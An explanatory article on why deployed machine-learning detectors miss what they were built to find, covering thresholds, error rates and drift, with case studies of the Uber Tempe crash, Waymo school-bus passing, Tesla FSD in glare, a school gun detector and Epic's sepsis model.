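# When machine learning systems in use miss what they were built to detect

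## What a miss is and how it comes about

A detector is a computer system that scores each case it examines and raises an alarm or takes some other action when the score passes a set level. Hospitals use detectors to find sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patient records. Schools use them to find guns in camera footage, carmakers to find pedestrians in road images, and universities to find chatbot-written text in essays. Many detectors are now built with machine learning rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect examples that people have labelled as containing the target or not, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. In use, these systems sometimes fail to flag a clear case of what they were built to find. This error is called a miss or, in statistics, a false negative.

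### From a score to an alarm

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, uses a spam filter as its example. The filter gives each email a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the email is spam. To turn this score into a decision, the designers choose a threshold, and every email that scores above it goes to the spam folder. Suppose one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the first does. If the email that scored 0.51 is spam, raising the threshold causes a miss, even though the filter's estimate for that email has not changed.

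Every case ends in one of four ways. A real case that sets off the alarm is a true positive, and a real case that does not is a miss. A harmless case that sets off the alarm is a false alarm, or false positive, and a harmless case that does not is a true negative. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, define the usual ratios for medical tests, and the definitions carry over to any detector:

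- Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers also call recall, is true positives divided by all real cases.
- Specificity is true negatives divided by all harmless cases.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is true positives divided by all alarms.

Suppose that 10,000 cases come in and 100 of them are real. With a sensitivity of 90%, the detector catches 90 and misses 10. With a specificity of 95%, it raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, or 495 of them. Of the 585 alarms in total, 90, or about 15%, are correct. The operator gets tired of the false alarms and sets a stricter threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 99%.

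| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Real cases caught | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 15% | about 41% |

Twenty of the 30 misses at the stricter setting come from the threshold alone. The detector gave those cases the same scores as before, but the operator raised the threshold above them. The change also removed 396 false alarms, roughly 20 for each extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from the detector's properties.

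Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should follow from this trade-off between false alarms and misses. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. In discussions, clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% (up to 19 needless operations for each needed one) to 40% (up to three for every two). Doctors who agree about the model can therefore disagree widely about how many missed cancers are acceptable.

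Commercial detectors make the same choice, sometimes openly. Turnitin, whose software checks student essays, gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels those above a threshold as AI-written. The company aims to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 human-written documents, and accepts misses to achieve this. It says an essay it marks as 50% machine-written could contain as much as 65%. It also withholds any percentage under 20%. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, described "the trade-off of missing some AI-written text" as a core design principle in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

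The table also shows how far sensitivity can lie from the share of alarms that are right. People mix the two up easily. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that comes back positive for about 86% of men with prostate cancer, from which it seems natural, and is wrong, to conclude that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer. Positive predictive value depends on a third quantity, the share of cases that are real, which statisticians call prevalence:

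positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the looser threshold, the share of alarms that are correct is (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 0.15. When real cases are rare, the harmless ones are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

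Researchers often compare detectors before choosing a threshold, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it a weak guide to misses. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. No patient could then reach the 10% threshold, so the model would miss every cancer.

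### Three failures that go by one name

People who say a system missed something may mean that it could never recognise the pattern. From the day a hospital installs it, a sepsis model might give low scores to patients whose illness begins in an unusual way. To establish this, a researcher needs many real cases identified by some means other than the model.

They may also mean that the system no longer detects something it once did. For example, the mail filter stopped a certain fraud last month but lets it through today. A single miss proves very little, because the filter may always have let some of these messages through. Showing that the system has gotten worse requires a record of its earlier success, ideally on the same messages. Engineers use the term "negative flip" for a case that a system got right before an update and gets wrong after it. An update can improve average performance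 and still cause many negative flips.

A system can also miss things because someone is trying to get past it, and its average detection rate then doesn't show how well it will resist. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 fraudulent messages from senders who don't adapt. A sender who can keep trying needs to find only one wording that passes, and can then use it a million times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, covers attacks but not ordinary inaccuracy. According to the guide, even an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers, without knowing how the model works inside, can now often succeed with fewer than 1,000 tries.

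### Causes

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer (target present or absent), the shift can be in P(X), the mix of inputs; P(Y), how common the target is; or P(Y | X), the correct answer for a given input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, divides distribution shift in those models the same way.

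Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime photographs and used at night. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-testing toolkit, describes a vehicle detector trained on images from clear days and used in heavy fog. A truck in fog should still be labelled a truck, but the training data had few or no examples in fog, so the detector's score there is little more than a guess based on clear-weather images. Hospitals have less visible versions of this, such as a new instrument, a different way of recording data or an older group of patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word drift only for gradual changes.

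Label shift is a change in how common the target is, without a change in what real or harmless cases look like. The difference in influenza rates between January and July is a familiar example. Pure label shift changes the number of misses and false alarms but not sensitivity or specificity. If real cases in the 10,000 rise from 100 to 1,000, the looser threshold misses 100 of them instead of 10, and about 67% of its alarms are right. If they fall to 10, it misses one, but fewer than 2% of its alarms are right, which gives the people who answer them a strong reason to raise the threshold or stop looking. Pure cases are probably uncommon. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity as stable for practical purposes but concede that it can vary with the population, and an epidemic may well change how ill patients are as well as how many there are.

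Concept drift is a change in what the target looks like or means, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. Emails about a parcel awaiting collection once came mostly from couriers, but the same wording may now come mostly from thieves. For detectors of machine-written text, the target changes whenever a company releases a new language model. Turnitin publishes a list of the models whose text it can detect. The newest entries date from March 2026, and the same page also describes an update from October. Prose from a new model is also a new kind of input, so this example involves more than one form of drift. *Drift Happens* (2026) notes that the forms rarely occur alone.

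An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or chosen to make the system err. The alteration is often so slight that a person still recognises the input at once. Some early examples, from 2004, involved spam filters. A simple filter adds up a weight for each word, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds legitimate-looking words until the total drops below the threshold. Students can do something similar with "humanizer" programs, which reword chatbot prose so that detectors don't flag it. Turnitin trains its software against these programs but refuses to say which ones it can detect, because that would tell students which to avoid.

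A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what people mean by the target. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that recognises cows well but fails when a cow is on a beach, because it relied largely on grass. A more serious example is a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Such a model would give a sick patient at a hospital with little pneumonia a low score for reasons unrelated to the patient's lungs. Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts like these because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the grass or the token predicts the answer equally well in both.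 Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not eliminate shortcuts.

When developers train a network on something new, the adjustments can overwrite what it learned before. For example, a photo app that learns to label a new pet might then fail to find the old one. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Turnitin warns that its detection abilities are likely to change as it adapts its model to newer chatbots, though it does not say that any have been lost. Before each update, it runs the new version on more than 700,000 papers that predate ChatGPT. This test can reveal new false alarms, but because the papers contain no machine-written text, it cannot reveal whether the new version misses a kind that the old one caught.

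Sometimes a system misses a target because its sensors never capture it, a problem that more training can't fix. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a schoolmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, and the school's gun-detection software raised no alarm. District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, Amanda Musa reported for CNN. The supplier, Omnilert, told WPLN News for *He survived the Antioch High shooting* that its software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of those in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. Omnilert said the same camera later triggered an alarm when police had their guns drawn. A wounded student is suing Omnilert, so the company has an obvious interest in its version, but both accounts attribute the miss to what the cameras captured.

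### Kinds of evidence

Someone who responds to a false alarm finds nothing there and so discovers the error, but a miss gives nobody a reason to look. It is discovered only if the target becomes apparent in some other way, or if a researcher checks the unflagged cases against an independent source of correct answers. Subasri and colleagues note that in hospitals those answers are hard to get in time.

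Accident and defect investigators start from a miss that did harm, and can reconstruct what the sensors recorded, what the software computed and what it did next. They can establish the cause of one event, but not how often such events happen. Measuring that rate requires a test on many cases, preferably an external validation, which runs the finished system on data from a place or group that its makers did not use. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that 81% of 86 deep-learning systems in radiology did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUROC. To find out whether a system has declined, researchers have to follow one detector over time, because a low score in a new hospital does not show this.

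Researchers use experiments to find out what causes misses. They change one thing in the input, or train a network further on new material, and compare the scores before and after. This leaves open whether the laboratory change resembles anything that happens in use. Mathematical theory can show that some misses are unavoidable under stated assumptions, but such results are useful only to the extent that the assumptions hold in practice.

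A person is less likely to catch what a machine misses if the two tend to miss the same cases. Researchers measure this tendency as error consistency, the extent to which two observers err on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would both be wrong on about 1% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 10% if they always erred on the same cases. Low error consistency does not guarantee that the pair does well, because people show automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's output when their own judgment would have been better. Measuring what the two catch together requires a trial that compares people working with the machine to people working without it.

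## What accident and defect investigations found

A detection system can fail at any step from sensing to acting. The sensor has to capture the target, the software has to recognise it and, if it moves, predict where it will go, and the system then has to act or get a person to act. Investigators with access to the recordings can follow a single case through these steps and find where it went wrong. In the United States, two federal agencies do this for cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can demand a recall.

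### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The radar first registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software classified every object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

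| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and the next lane | Drove on |
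| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted where an object would go from a goal based on the object's class and from its tracking history, the positions at which the sensors had already registered it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was given the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the history and started again. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal, treated them as standing still, and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's way.

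The predictions in the table alternate because the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's class. Immediately after a change, it predicted no movement. When a class lasted for more than one reading, the software combined a fraction of a second of history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a cyclist, and predicted that the object would continue along the next lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction had the object crossing the road, although its successive positions, taken together, would have shown it moving toward the car's lane.

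Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either. Away from a crosswalk, the software did not assign pedestrians a goal. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only if it consistently classified the object as a pedestrian from one reading to the next, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, and the company's training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for them.

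The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, although its classification was still wrong. Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency, so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The company called this "action suppression" and said it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The car travelled roughly 60 feet in that second and gave the operator no signal that the delay had begun.

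Once the second had passed, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. Uber limited the braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how fast it could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, which is longer than the car had left when the emergency began. Because the car could not avoid the collision within these limits, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber's design reduced false alarms but increased misses, much as a strict threshold does, and the company relied on the operator to catch what the software missed.

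The operator appears to have been watching a television show on her phone, since her account was streaming one throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down toward the centre console for 34% of the driving time, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no input from her at that time. Four days later, a police officer drove the same car toward the site at the same hour and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

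Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars but made the operator's job harder. The company had video of its operators but seldom reviewed it, and investigators found no sign that, before the crash, anyone had looked at the video of the operator involved. The NTSB found that Uber had no effective measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a mostly reliable machine to stop paying attention.

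The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, at about the point when Uber's software had detected an emergency but delayed braking. Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse.

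The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It reasoned that the software was experimental and expected to fail sometimes, so safety depended on Uber's precautions for those failures. This explains why the crash happened, but not why the software missed a person it had registered 5.6 seconds earlier. The evidence suggests the software missed her because it discarded her tracking history and had no provision for jaywalkers.

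Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the class changed, and to treat crossing in the middle of a block as something pedestrians do. The company also removed action suppression, a one-second delay before braking, let the braking build up four times as fast, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This supports the diagnosis, though the engineers knew in advance which case the new version had to pass. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. By then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, where a car has more time to react, so the delay may still have prevented some false alarms at 45 mph.

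### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along its other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry in October.

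Waymo explained the cause in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These features depend on predicting what the other vehicle is about to do, because a car stopped in front of a bus obstructs it only if the bus is about to pull away. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what others on the road intend. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

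This was a different kind of miss from the one in Tempe. The car had responded to the bus but then gave more weight to its supposed obstruction than to the stop arm. Testing how well the cars recognise school buses would probably not have revealed the problem. Waymo says that the features for priority vehicles already existed and led to this behaviour only after the August release. If that is right, these encounters were negative flips, errors that the update introduced. The only public evidence for this is Waymo's own statement, and it does not rule out that older versions passed school buses for other reasons.

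Waymo told NHTSA that its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights, and it includes other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

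On November 20, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street. The district said that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had said the software was up to date, according to The Washington Times. Because Waymo installed the fix in stages, some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it yet.

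The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo did not, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It believed that the new software was sufficient. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, but they needed no further work because they already had the update.

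On January 12, 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo completed the fix, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. It was daylight and clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed, based on video. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars.

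The fault that Waymo described in the recall does not explain this incident, because the car stopped and waited for an answer, which was wrong. The worker's mistake was only part of the miss. The software had the lights and stop arms of a school bus in front of it, in good weather, but still needed a worker's answer, and it relied on that answer alone. The NTSB has not yet said why the worker answered as they did or, in its preliminary account, what they could see from Michigan. It is harder to tell a flashing light from one that is off in a still image, for example, than in a video. The agency is also looking into other incidents in Austin, including one two days later with a bus on a route for children with special needs.

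On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the fix from an earlier Waymo recall was adequate and what caused the incidents that happened after it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it has identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

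Both statements can be true. Waymo's cars can pass a bus without getting a ticket if nobody records them or nobody follows up the recording, and schools are closed for much of the summer. The information NHTSA has made public shows that the cars kept passing buses after the fix, but they could have done so much less often than before. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA's count covers most of that year, most incidents could have come after the fix even at a much lower rate. The actual numbers might settle this, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the total as confidential.

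### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and rely only on cameras. Cameras produce poor images in low sun, dust or fog, so Tesla added software that it calls a degradation detection system. The software should detect when the images become too poor and warn the driver in time to take over. If it fails to, the car keeps driving with poor images and the driver doesn't know.

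NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes, in which one person died and one was hurt. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

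The two failures probably have a common source, because FSD looks for the car ahead in the same camera images that Tesla's degradation software checks for faults. Glare that hides a car can look like a bright, empty road rather than a fault. A second kind of sensor would at least provide a reading to compare with the cameras, and sun glare does not affect radar, which uses radio waves. NHTSA reviewed Tesla's decision to do without radar but does not say that radar would have prevented any of these crashes.

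One of the nine crashes, in November 2023, was fatal. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing the raw camera signal, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of vision from glare.

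On March 18, 2026, NHTSA raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, in which it examines a suspected defect in more depth before deciding whether to seek a recall. Until then, the inquiry had covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. The step means NHTSA considers the evidence worrying, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

### The gun at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of his school, Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The gun-detection software running on the school's cameras raised no alarm. The district had agreed to pay the software's maker, Omnilert, $1 million under a two-year contract.

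Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* quotes Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, as saying that the weapon "was not visible" because of where the shooter was, and reports his claim that the system had not failed to recognise a firearm. The district also attributed the miss to the position of the cameras. About a year later, the company gave a narrower explanation in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, saying that the attacker had not brandished the gun in view of cameras "running visual gun detection". Omnilert now advises schools to switch the software on for every eligible camera.

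If no camera could see the gun, the school needed more cameras or better-placed ones, but if a camera without the software could see it, the school already had footage that nothing was analysing. Omnilert's later wording suggests that some of the school's cameras were not running the software, so the second explanation is plausible, but the public evidence does not settle which is correct.

The software later raised an alarm when police had their guns drawn, which shows that it was running and could recognise some guns in that building. The alarm is weaker evidence that the software would have flagged the attacker's pistol in the few seconds available, had the pistol been in view. In Tempe, investigators could check the company's account against the sensor data. Here the explanations come from the supplier, Omnilert, and its customer, and Omnilert is defending a lawsuit by the wounded student,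 as WPLN News reported. If the case gets far enough, the court may order Omnilert to hand over its camera settings and logs.

Knowing where a miss arose also helps in choosing the remedy. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a knife through an entry scanner made by another company, Evolv, and stabbed a schoolmate. The school district responded by making the scanner more sensitive. The false alarm rate then doubled, according to a federal complaint that Gizmodo describes. The same remedy would not have helped at Antioch, because the gun did not appear in the camera image. It could also have done harm by causing more false alarms. Outside a high school near Baltimore, police drew their weapons on a 16-year-old student after Omnilert's software mistook a crumpled bag of Doritos for a gun.

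### Causes without rates

Measuring how often misses like these happen would also require counting the cases the systems handled correctly, but those cases leave no wreckage, tickets or complaints.

Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, so the software must have encountered many too, but the NTSB does not say how many it handled well and in how many cases the operators took over. The company's accident records would not have revealed the weakness, because none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved a car striking a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car.

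Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, so NHTSA inferred that the Atlanta incident was probably not the only one. Most of those miles involved no school bus, however, so a useful failure rate would have to be based on how often a Waymo car met a bus with its stop arm out. The 25 violations recorded in Austin and Atlanta would mean the cars failed in one of every ten encounters if there had been 250, and in one of every thousand if there had been 25,000. Nobody outside the company can say which is closer. These cases alone don't allow a comparison with human drivers either. Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, but the video does not show how many stop for buses on other mornings.

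The misses are hard to count. Waymo's recall report gives 12 citations, the Austin district's letter gives 19 incidents, and NHTSA's table, as Bot Mutiny found, gives eight citations from the same district. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm. A district with such cameras will find more violations than one without them, even if the cars behave identically in both. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that some may have gone unreported as a result. The count of nine crashes among 2.4 million vehicles may therefore be incomplete. It also can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody has published how often those cars drove into glare with FSD switched on.

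There is even less evidence on gun detectors. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well commercial systems work in schools. A district learns of a missed gun when someone fires it or staff find it, so guns that students carry past the cameras and take home are not counted.

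## Independent tests of products in use

Testers measure how often a product misses through external validation. They choose a set of cases, such as every patient who stayed in a hospital during one year, and establish the true answer for each without using the product. Then they run the product as its maker sells it, at a threshold a customer would use, and compare its alarms with the true answers.

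Testers must decide which cases to include, what counts as a real case, how early an alarm must come to be useful, and where to set the threshold. Several teams have tested the same sepsis model, and several have tested the same detectors of machine-written text. They have rated these products anywhere from nearly perfect to useless, and much of the variation comes from how they made those decisions.

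### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems makes software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model multiplies items in a patient's record by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes during the patient's stay. Epic developed the model on data from three health care organisations.

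The University of Michigan's hospital was not one of them. A team there examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The team counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other counts follow by subtraction:

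| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised no alert for 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. It raised an alert for 6,971 stays, almost one in five, and 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Karandeep Singh, one of the testers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that even a doctor who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

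Staff who keep answering false alarms tend to start dismissing all of them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. The table counts an alert as a success even if a doctor dismissed it, so more patients may have gone unnoticed in practice than the 1,709 in the bottom row. Alert fatigue also makes it hard to reduce misses by lowering the threshold. In reply to a different study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that "each organization chooses the threshold score that determines when alerts appear." But the stays without an alert at Michigan included about 17 without sepsis for every missed case, so a much lower threshold would have produced many more false alarms.

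### What counts as sepsis

Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. Singh attributes the difference to how each side decided who had sepsis and when it began. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed for it, and dated the onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that billing habits differ between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria. He criticizes Epic for measuring something of little use to a hospital, not for miscalculating.

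Some evidence supports this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another team that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Dutta and colleagues also measured directly how much the definition matters. They ran a newer version of Epic's model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing clinicians the scores, and checked the same scores from 198,494 visits against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition behind hospitals' quality reports to Medicare (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally (3,881 cases).

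None of these definitions identifies every patient who had sepsis. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they recognise an infection only if someone ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as not having it. If the model also raised no alarm, the test records a correct result. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own data. The limit matters because the patients whom doctors overlook most need an alarm.

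### Scores that follow the doctors

Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order could raise the patient's score and set off an alert before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A test based only on the criteria would count this as an early catch, although the alert gave the doctor no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off came before a doctor had ordered any of four things that suggest suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of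 very ill patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

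At 0.47, the model was no better than guessing. It had appeared to predict sepsis mainly because its scores rose after doctors had begun to act, which suggests that it was partly using signs in the record that they already suspected sepsis.

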